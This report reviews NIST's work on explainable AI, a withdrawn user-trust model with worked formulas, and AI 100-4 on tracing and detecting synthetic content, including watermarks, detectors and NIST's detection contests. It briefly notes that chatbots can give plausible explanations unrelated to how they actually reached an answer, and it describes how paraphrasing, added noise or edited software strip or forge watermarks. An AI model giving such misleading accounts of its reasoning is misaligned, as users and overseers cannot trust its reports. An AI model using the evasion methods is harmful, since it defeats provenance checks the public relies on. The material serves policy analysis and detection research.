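Burt and Hall had asked for ways to measure explanation accuracy, because lenders feared spending years and millions of dollars on a technique that regulators would then reject. The final text describes several. In one, researchers delete the pixels that an explanation marks as important and see how far the model's score falls. If the score hardly changes, the explanation probably picked out the wrong pixels. But Phillips and colleagues set no pass mark, and they found little work on measuring knowledge limits. Microsoft (2020) thought universal metrics impractical because audiences and situations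 differ so much, and ITI asked NIST to make clear that nobody should yet use the principles to test or certify products. That caution still applies to the final version, which a lender could use to organise a review of its explanations but not to prove that they are good enough.

### Do people meet the principles?

Phillips and colleagues also ask whether people can explain their own decisions, and conclude from psychological research that they mostly do it badly.

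People readily give reasons, but having to put a judgement into words can make it worse. In studies of lie detection, people did poorly when asked outright whether someone was lying, and better when researchers inferred their judgement from an indirect sorting task. Explanations also confuse their audience. One review found that most of the ways experts present forensic evidence to juries are misleading or easy to misunderstand.

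Experiments on *choice blindness* show that people's explanations of their own choices can be inaccurate. Participants misremember a choice and then give reasons for a selection they never made. Researchers have found this with the taste of jam, the smell of tea, and moral attitudes. The results on knowledge limits are more mixed. People, including experts, are poor at estimating their ability relative to others, but their confidence in a particular answer predicts whether it is right at better than chance, and they often notice their own errors without being told.

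Haga and Vickers wanted NIST to cut this comparison. They objected that it covered only human weaknesses, mixed up novices and experts, and gave no way to measure a machine against a person. They suggested that if NIST kept it, it should look at people trained to explain things, such as teachers and science journalists. NIST kept the comparison but didn't adopt that suggestion. The section reviews separate studies, and it can't show whether a given AI system explains itself better or worse than a person such as a loan officer.

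People's failure to meet the principles doesn't justify the same failure in a machine. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, asked NIST to call human performance a baseline and to add that matching or beating it is not enough. The final text calls it a baseline but omits the warning. The institute's point is good because a bank can use the same faulty system on millions of applicants, while a loan officer who invents reasons affects only their own applicants.

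### Explanations from language models

In 2021 Phillips and colleagues knew of no system that could explain itself in a two-way conversation, with the person asking follow-up questions and the system able to ask its own. Chatbots now do this routinely, which makes the distinction between the second and third principles more important. When a user asks a chatbot why it gave an answer, it generates more text. This text is usually easy to understand, but the reason it gives may be plausible and still have had little to do with the original answer, much as in the choice-blindness experiments.

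The pixel-deletion test suggests a way to check. If a model gives a job application a lower score and the stated reason is lack of experience, a tester can add the experience and see whether the score changes. The stated reason is suspect if the score stays the same, but the explanation may be incomplete even if the score changes, because the model might also be responding to the applicant's name.

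The knowledge limits principle is difficult to apply to chatbots for a different reason. A bird classifier has an obvious domain, but developers offer chatbots for almost any question, so it is hard to say which conditions they were not designed for. Applying the principle then depends mostly on the system's confidence in its output.

### A trustworthy system and a trusted one

Phillips and colleagues assume that a lack of explanations can affect how much people trust a system. The Center for Data Innovation (2020), a think tank, questioned how much explanations matter. It cited a 2019 study in which people did not trust an inaccurate classifier, no matter how accurate its explanations were. Haga and Vickers added that more trust is not always better, and that explanations should help people trust a system only as much as its performance justifies.

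NISTIR 8332, *Trust and Artificial Intelligence* (Stanton and Jensen, 2021), distinguishes a *trustworthy* system, which has the right technical properties, from a *trusted* one, which people are willing to rely on. It borrows an example from early research on automation, in which some people use cash machines and others refuse. The machines are the same, so the difference must lie in the people. Distrust can also be useful. In one experiment, people saw the numbers 2, 4, 6 and had to work out the rule behind them. Most guessed "add two" and tried only sequences that fitted. Those whom the researchers had primed to feel distrust were more likely to try sequences that broke their guess, which is the way to discover that the rule is any increasing series.

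For a user *u*, a system *s* and a context *a*, Stanton and Jensen write trust as

T(u, s, a) = f(UTP(u), PST(u, s, a))

UTP is *user trust potential*, a person's general readiness to trust AI, which may depend on personality, culture, age, gender, technical skill and experience. PST is *perceived system trustworthiness*, how trustworthy the system seems to that person for that task. NISTIR 8332 leaves the function f open, but as an illustration it multiplies the two, treating each as a probability between 0 and 1.

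PST in turn combines user experience (UX), which is mainly how easy the system is to use, with *perceived technical trustworthiness* (PTT). Again they leave the function open and multiply for illustration. PTT is a sum over nine characteristics: accuracy, reliability, resiliency, objectivity, security, explainability, safety, accountability and privacy. For each characteristic *c*,

PTT = Σ p_c × s_c, where p_c = q_c / Σ q_i and s_c = m_c / r_a

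Here q_c is the user's rating, from 1 to 10, of how much the characteristic matters, and Σ q_i is the sum of all nine ratings. The characteristic's *pertinence*, p_c, is q_c divided by Σ q_i, so the nine pertinences add up to 1. Its measured value is m_c, and r_a is the perceived risk of the task, also from 1 to 10. The *sufficiency*, s_c, is m_c divided by r_a, and represents how good the measured value seems given that risk.

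The draft compares a doctor using a diagnostic system in critical care with a student using a music recommender. NIST's announcement of the draft (2021) used cancer diagnosis as the medical example instead. Stanton and Jensen invented the inputs below as illustrations.

| | Medical diagnosis | Music recommendation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Perceived risk, r_a | 10 | 2 |
| Importance of accuracy, q_c | 9 | 9 |
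| Total of all nine ratings | 65 | 44 |
| Pertinence of accuracy, p_c | 0.138 | 0.205 |
| Measured accuracy, m_c | 90% | 90% |
| Sufficiency of accuracy, s_c | 0.09 | 0.45 |
| Contribution of accuracy, p_c × s_c | 0.012 | 0.092 |
| PTT, all nine characteristics | 0.074 | 0.288 |

The draft misprints the medical pertinence as 0.1238, which makes its figure for accuracy's contribution slightly lower, at 0.011. It calculates the contribution only for accuracy, but its other numbers are enough to work out the last row. The same 90% accuracy contributes over seven times as much to trust in the music system as in the medical one, which matches the intuition that a poor song choice matters less than a wrong diagnosis.

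The music system's perceived trustworthiness comes out almost four times as high as the medical system's, even though it equals the medical system on four of the nine measured values and is worse on the other five. This happens because the formula divides by risk. The pertinences add up to 1 and no measured value exceeds 100%, so PTT can never be higher than 1/r_a, and a flawless diagnostic system would score 0.1 in critical care. If the factors are multiplied, even a doctor fully disposed to trust AI, using a perfect interface, would have at most a 10% chance of trusting the system. That is implausible, since people trust aeroplanes despite the high stakes.

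Another problem is that adding up the characteristics lets a good score on one make up for a failure on another. The doctor gives accountability the highest possible importance and the system scores 0% on it, but this only removes one term from the sum. Both problems come from the illustrative formulas, and a different f or g could avoid at least the cap on overall trust.

### Critics and withdrawal

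The Future of Life Institute's *AI User Trust Comments* (2021) raised a more basic problem. In the medical example, the user is the doctor, but the patient will suffer from a wrong diagnosis. A patient may distrust the doctor whatever the doctor thinks of the system, and the equation includes only one person. The institute proposed accounting for both.

It also asked for a tenth characteristic, *loyalty*, meaning whose interests a system serves. A diagnostic system could keep down the hospital's costs or protect the doctor from lawsuits at the patient's expense, and the equation could still give it a high score. A smaller complaint was that the draft lacked a table of definitions listed in its table of contents.

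Measurement was the main weakness, and Stanton and Jensen acknowledged it. They listed seven open research questions, including how to rate risk and what scale to use for sufficiency. In NIST's announcement, Stanton described the model as based entirely on other people's research and asked what experimental work might validate it. On its project page, NIST (2021) said it would review all comments before publishing a final version, but it did not publish one.

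NIST withdrew the draft on 4 January 2023, about three weeks before it published the AI RMF. The withdrawal notice gives no reason and lists no replacement, so it is unclear whether the framework made the draft redundant.

Seven of the draft's nine characteristics appear under the same or nearly the same names in the AI RMF's list of seven, where some entries combine two properties. The other two, accuracy and objectivity, are close to the AI RMF's validity and fairness. This overlap is weak evidence that the draft influenced the AI RMF, because Stanton and Jensen took their list from NIST's wider work on trustworthy AI. The AI RMF's characteristics all describe the system and don't include the user's disposition and perceptions, which were Stanton and Jensen's own contribution.

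NISTIR 8312 has a clearer counterpart in the framework, the characteristic "explainable and interpretable". Clark (2020), of the software company Monitaur, had asked NIST to treat these as separate properties, using interpretability for how a model works and explainability for whether people can understand its result. David Broniatowski, who co-wrote NISTIR 8312, argued for a similar distinction in a separate NIST report in 2021.

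NIST continued its work on trust after the withdrawal. It keeps the old project page for historical purposes and describes the project as the foundation of its newer research on measuring user trust and a continuing influence on its human-centred AI programme. The withdrawn report has therefore had some effect within NIST itself.

Citations are the clearest evidence that NISTIR 8312 has been taken up outside NIST. Law firms told their clients about the draft within days, in Inside Global Tech and in the Hunton Privacy Blog's *NIST Publishes Proposed Principles for Explainable AI Systems* (2020). Inside Global Tech also noted that the draft lacked detailed guidance for organisations, and pointed readers to the UK data protection regulator, which had published more practical advice on explaining AI decisions three months earlier. Companies can still cite NISTIR 8312 on explanation because it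 remains final, but they can cite the withdrawn NISTIR 8332 on trust only as a record of what NIST once proposed.

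## Tracing and detecting synthetic content: AI 100-4

AI 100-4 surveys ways to tell whether AI produced a picture, recording or article. Someone who comes across such content online may not know, whereas NIST's reports on explanation and trust mostly concern people who know they are dealing with an AI system.

According to NIST's *Develop a report on authenticating, labeling, or detecting synthetic content*, section 4.5(a) of President Biden's 2023 executive order required the Secretary of Commerce to report to the White House budget director and the national security adviser. The report had to cover existing and potential standards and tools for tracing, labelling and detecting synthetic content. The order also called for ways to stop generative AI from producing sexual images of children, or of real people without their consent.

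NIST released a draft of AI 100-4 on 29 April 2024 and took comments until 2 June. Its Editorial Review Board approved the final text on 18 November, and the AI Safety Institute announced it two days later, as the law firm Baker McKenzie noted in *United States AI Safety Institute releases its first synthetic content guidance report*. The title page names no authors, but NIST's publication record credits Chandra, Dunietz and colleagues (2024).

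### Origins, not truth

The final text, NIST's *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (2024), uses the executive order's definition of synthetic content: images, video, audio or text that algorithms, including AI, have "significantly altered or generated". Read literally, this definition covers much ordinary photo editing, but NIST focuses on uses of AI that affect how people interpret the content.

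AI 100-4 covers *digital content transparency*, which means documenting where content came from and how it changed, and giving people access to that information. The report is an overview of techniques and sets no standard. It does not address whether content is true. A genuine photo of an old flood, captioned as if it happened yesterday, could pass every check in the report, while the checks would identify a harmless AI illustration as synthetic. NIST warns that a technical check can create false trust in cases like the flood photo.

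### Signed metadata

Metadata is descriptive information stored in a file or in a separate database. A camera can record when it took a photo, and an image generator can record that it made one. Anyone who edits the file can change these fields, so the camera or program may also sign them:

1. It calculates a short code, called a hash, from the photo and its metadata.
2. It signs the code with a private key, which it keeps secret.
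3. A *certificate authority*, an organisation that checks identities, vouches that the matching public key belongs to the signer.
4. The recipient's software uses the public key to check that nobody has changed the photo or metadata since, and looks up whether it trusts the authority.

The best-known specification comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group. The specification covers images, audio and video, and can record each edit, so in principle a reader could trace a photo from the camera to a news site.

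A valid signature shows who vouched for the metadata but not that the metadata is correct. NIST gives the example of a camera whose software alters a photo with AI before signing it. Cameras often work offline and have to store their private keys on the device, which makes the keys easier to steal. Attackers have also broken into certificate authorities, which lets them issue certificates under false names.

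Social media platforms often strip metadata from uploads, partly to protect users' privacy. Metadata also disappears when someone copies raw text from one program to another. Until most content from honest sources carries provenance data, its absence therefore proves very little. News organisations have particular difficulty because they buy material from freelancers and eyewitnesses, who are less likely to have the tools or a certificate.

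### Watermarks

A watermark is part of the content, so it can survive when a platform strips the metadata. Some watermarks are visible, like the logo across a stock photo, while others need a detector. A simple covert method changes the least significant bit of selected pixels. The change is invisible, but compression can destroy it. More robust methods spread the signal through the image, for instance by adding a pattern to the random noise that a diffusion model turns into a picture.

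Text is harder to watermark because it offers fewer places to hide a signal. A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. In one scheme NIST describes, software uses a hash to divide the vocabulary into "green" and "red" tokens before the model chooses each token, and makes the model favour green ones. A detector with the same rule repeats the divisions and counts the green tokens.

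As an illustration, take a text of 200 tokens and a scheme that favours half the vocabulary. An unmarked text should have about 100 green tokens, with a standard deviation of √(200 × ½ × ½) = √50, or about 7.1. If the detector counts 130, then

z = (130 − 100)/√50 ≈ 4.2

Assuming that the tokens are independent, fewer than one in 50,000 unmarked texts would reach that score by chance. If someone paraphrases the text so that half the tokens are green only as often as chance predicts, the expected count of green tokens drops to 115 and z to 2.1, a score that about one unmarked text in 60 would reach. In an 800-token text with the same initial share of green tokens, z would be 8.5 before the same degree of paraphrasing and 4.2 after it.

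The studies NIST cites fit this arithmetic. Repeated paraphrasing cut the detection rate to as little as 20% for texts of about 225 words, but in practical settings paraphrasing had only a slight effect on texts longer than about 400 words. Length doesn't help if there is only one sensible answer, as with "1 + 1 =", because there is then no choice of tokens in which to hide a signal.

Image watermarks can also be removed. Researchers have proved that if a watermark changes an image's pixels only slightly, adding noise and then removing the noise can reliably destroy the mark. Watermarks built into the whole generation process may be safer, but researchers have removed some of those too. Anyone who runs an open model can usually switch off watermarking by editing the software around the model, without retraining it.

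Attackers can also forge the origin of content, which could let them blame a company for something its model never produced. In one experiment, attackers produced text that a detector attributed to another company's model 80% of the time. Publishing the detection method lets everyone check content but also helps forgers test their work. If the method is kept private, users must ask each company separately. NIST lists a scheme that combines the advantages of both as a research topic.

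### Fingerprints

A digital fingerprint is a hash of a piece of content that can be looked up in a database. It adds nothing to the file, so there is nothing to strip out, but it works only for content already registered in the database.

Cryptographic hashes find only exact copies of an image, because changing a single pixel completely changes the hash. Perceptual hashes stay similar after compression or a change of colour, so they can find altered copies, but they also produce some false matches. They can leak information too, since researchers have reconstructed images from some of them.

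An AI company could keep a record of everything its model generates and check suspicious content against it. NIST mentions this approach only in a footnote because few researchers had studied whether it works at scale or how it would affect privacy, though it seems an obvious one for the large chatbot companies.

### Detectors and human judges

Detectors work without cooperation from whoever made the content. Most are classifiers trained on real and synthetic examples. They look for traces such as shadows that don't match the light or text that is too predictable, and give each item a score. The user picks a cutoff above which an item counts as synthetic.

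Studies often measure detectors by AUC, the probability that a random synthetic item gets a higher score than a random real one. Guessing gives 50%, or 0.5. The results that NIST collected vary widely:

| Medium | Reported performance |
| --- | --- |
| Images from generators not used in training | Accuracy of 61–70% in one study and 50–62% in another |
| Video | Accuracy of 62–99% in a 2023 survey |
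| Audio | Accuracy from 50% to well above 90% |
| Text | Near chance for short texts; AUC of about 90% at around 750 words |

The figures for images matter most in practice, because someone checking a suspicious picture rarely knows which generator might have made it. (One of the report's definitions needs care: it describes the equal error rate as the point where recall equals the false negative rate, which would be 50% for any detector. The usual definition compares false positives with false negatives.)

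People are an unreliable alternative. In a 2023 study, experienced chatbot users correctly classified between 61% and 100% of answers, depending on the language and subject. Another study that year found that people judging text did no better than chance, and a 2024 study found similar results for images, audio and video.

False accusations are a serious risk. Detectors flag the English of non-native writers more often than that of native writers, and teachers have wrongly accused students of cheating because of a detector's output. Even a good detector will wrongly flag a lot of human work where synthetic content is rare.

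Suppose a detector catches 90% of synthetic items and wrongly flags 5% of real ones, and 1% of items are synthetic. Out of 10,000 items, it would flag 90 of the 100 synthetic ones and 495 of the 9,900 real ones. Only 90 of its 585 flags, or about 15%, would be right. If half the items were synthetic, about 95% of its flags would be right.

The same detector has an accuracy of 95%, but a program that never flagged anything would score 99%. Some researchers therefore prefer to fix the false positive rate at a very low level, such as 0.01%, and measure how many synthetic items a detector still catches. NIST describes this measure but sets no threshold, because the tolerable error rate depends on what happens to people whose work is flagged.

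Someone must then decide what to tell the audience. When the BBC used AI to swap the faces of interviewees who wanted to stay anonymous, it told viewers so both in captions and aloud. NIST took that example from case studies gathered by the Partnership on AI, a non-profit, and warned that the case studies are self-reported. In one experiment, however, people trusted honest media less when its provenance data was marked incomplete than when they saw no provenance data. If that finding holds generally, showing patchy provenance data could do more harm than showing none, and the technology will be patchy for years.

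### Sexual abuse images

NIST describes measures against sexual images of children and intimate images made without consent. Developers can filter training data, block prompts and outputs, and test models before release. Platforms can share fingerprints of confirmed images and block copies.

Filtering training data is difficult at scale. Researchers found images of child abuse in LAION-5B, a widely used public dataset, although its developers had tried to remove harmful material. A model trained on clean data may still produce such images, because it can combine things it has learnt separately. Testing whether a model can produce them is also legally risky, since possessing or producing them is generally a crime and companies have no immunity for doing so in a test.

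With adults, the main difficulty is that an image doesn't show whether the person consented. Databases such as StopNCII.org therefore depend on victims to report images of themselves. Labelling an image as AI-generated does little for the person depicted, because the image can still humiliate them. NIST is realistic about these limits. The final text does say that sharing fingerprints "will prevent all harms" from such images, but the rest of the sentence makes clear that a "not" is missing.

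### What commenters asked for and what changed

The Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, praised the draft in its *Comment on NIST AI 100-4* (2024) but thought it treated each technique too much in isolation. The group wanted NIST to propose a continuing process in which developers, platforms, researchers and users would coordinate. In the final text, NIST says adoption will depend on coordination but proposes no such process. The group also asked NIST to say who should give independent researchers the data they need. NIST kept its long lists of research topics but did not assign that responsibility to anyone.

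The group had somewhat more success on sexual images. It asked NIST to treat child sexual abuse images separately from non-consensual images of adults, because a filter that removes all nudity would also suppress legal and educational material. The final text still covers both together, but it says the measures may not work equally well for each and repeatedly notes the problem of consent. The group also suggested discussing existing fingerprint databases and on-screen warnings to users, and the final text includes both.

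The Future of Privacy Forum (2024), a non-profit, pointed out that provenance data can expose the person who made the content. It asked for research on ways to record origins without revealing personal information, and for coordination with agencies such as the Federal Trade Commission, which was then working on a rule against impersonation. The final version of AI 100-4 discusses privacy at some length. It warns that covert watermarks carrying personal data are particularly worrying because users may not know they are there, and says that people will have more control if they can delete their metadata across different systems. It is hard to tell how much of this came from the forum, because the forum had already credited the draft with recognising the conflict between provenance and privacy.

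NIST's April draft gave "asserting ownership of content" as one of four aims and listed copyright problems among the harms. The final text drops both, leaving three aims. NIST's list of commenters includes three music industry associations, which presumably did not request these cuts. The final summary is also more cautious, adding that most of the approaches "may be years away from widespread deployment on mobile devices".

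### NIST's own tests

NIST has since begun to produce its own measurements. *2024 NIST GenAI (Pilot Study)* (Iyer, Seo and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest between systems that write summaries and systems that try to detect them. For each topic, NIST supplied 25 documents, and four people wrote summaries for comparison. Although 172 entities registered, only 14 organisations took part. By the last of three rounds, the detectors had to sort 1,683 summaries, 1,503 of them written by AI.

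The best detectors did very well. One had an AUC of about 0.997 against 26 sets of AI summaries. Others did no better than guessing against some generators, and some generators fooled most detectors. Some detectors also gave misleading scores. In the first round, one scored both human and GPT-3.5 summaries at or near zero, in effect labeling them all human.

Detectors seemed to improve over the three rounds, but Iyer and colleagues acknowledge that the test material changed between rounds. Five of the 11 detection teams also dropped out, so part of the improvement may come from which teams stayed.

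These results are better than a reader of AI 100-4 would expect for text, but they come from a narrow test. Every text was a summary written entirely by AI or entirely by a person, whereas many people now use AI to edit their own writing. NIST's baseline generators, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, are also far behind the models of late 2026. And AUC doesn't depend on how common synthetic items are, so a school can't work out from a score of 0.997 alone how many of its accusations would be right.

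NIST has designed a harder contest for 2026, which adds teams of prompters who try to get both accurate and misleading narratives out of the generators (NIST, 2026). Detectors must also predict what share of the public would believe a text. This is close to the subject of misinformation, which the AI Action Plan required NIST to remove from the AI RMF.

NIST's *GenAI* page for the contest counts a generator as successful if a detector's AUC against it is 0.5 or lower. In the pilot, one detector had an AUC of 0.008 against one set of summaries, which would count as a success for the generator. But the detector had separated AI from human text almost perfectly, with the labels reversed, so reversing its scores would make it an excellent detector.

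The page lists a trial run for September and October 2026 but no dates for the main phases. In October, NIST listed the text contest and one on image watermarks as under way, with image and audio detection still to come. It had already written a plan for a 2025 pilot on image detectors, its first step beyond text, but the programme's main page lists published results only for text. NIST therefore still has no public test to update the weakest figures in AI 100-4, those for images from unfamiliar generators.

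### Status and uptake

AI 100-4 has stayed in NIST's catalogue since the 2023 order was revoked. Its definition of synthetic content still refers to that order, but this makes no practical difference because the report quotes the definition in full.

The evidence that others have used AI 100-4 is thin and consists of citations. Iyer and colleagues use the report's division of detection into provenance checks, automated analysis and human judgement. But two of them, Yooyoung Lee and George Awad, co-wrote the report, so this shows continuity inside NIST more than outside influence. Baker McKenzie's mention of the report to its clients is also only a citation.

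Two laws require techniques that AI 100-4 covers, but both predate the final report, so neither can have adopted it. The EU's AI Act, adopted in June 2024, requires providers of generative AI to mark their output in a machine-readable way. California's AI Transparency Act, signed that September, requires large providers to embed hidden disclosures in images, video and audio and to offer a free detection tool. Guidance written under these laws since the final report could have drawn on it, but a reference to watermarks or metadata wouldn't show that, because both techniques are much older.

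The same caution applies to industry standards. C2PA had published its specification before NIST drafted AI 100-4. NIST describes the specification as an existing option and notes that most of the evaluation of it came from C2PA's own exercise to anticipate possible harms. A company that attaches C2PA metadata to its images is therefore following C2PA's specification, and not necessarily NIST's report.
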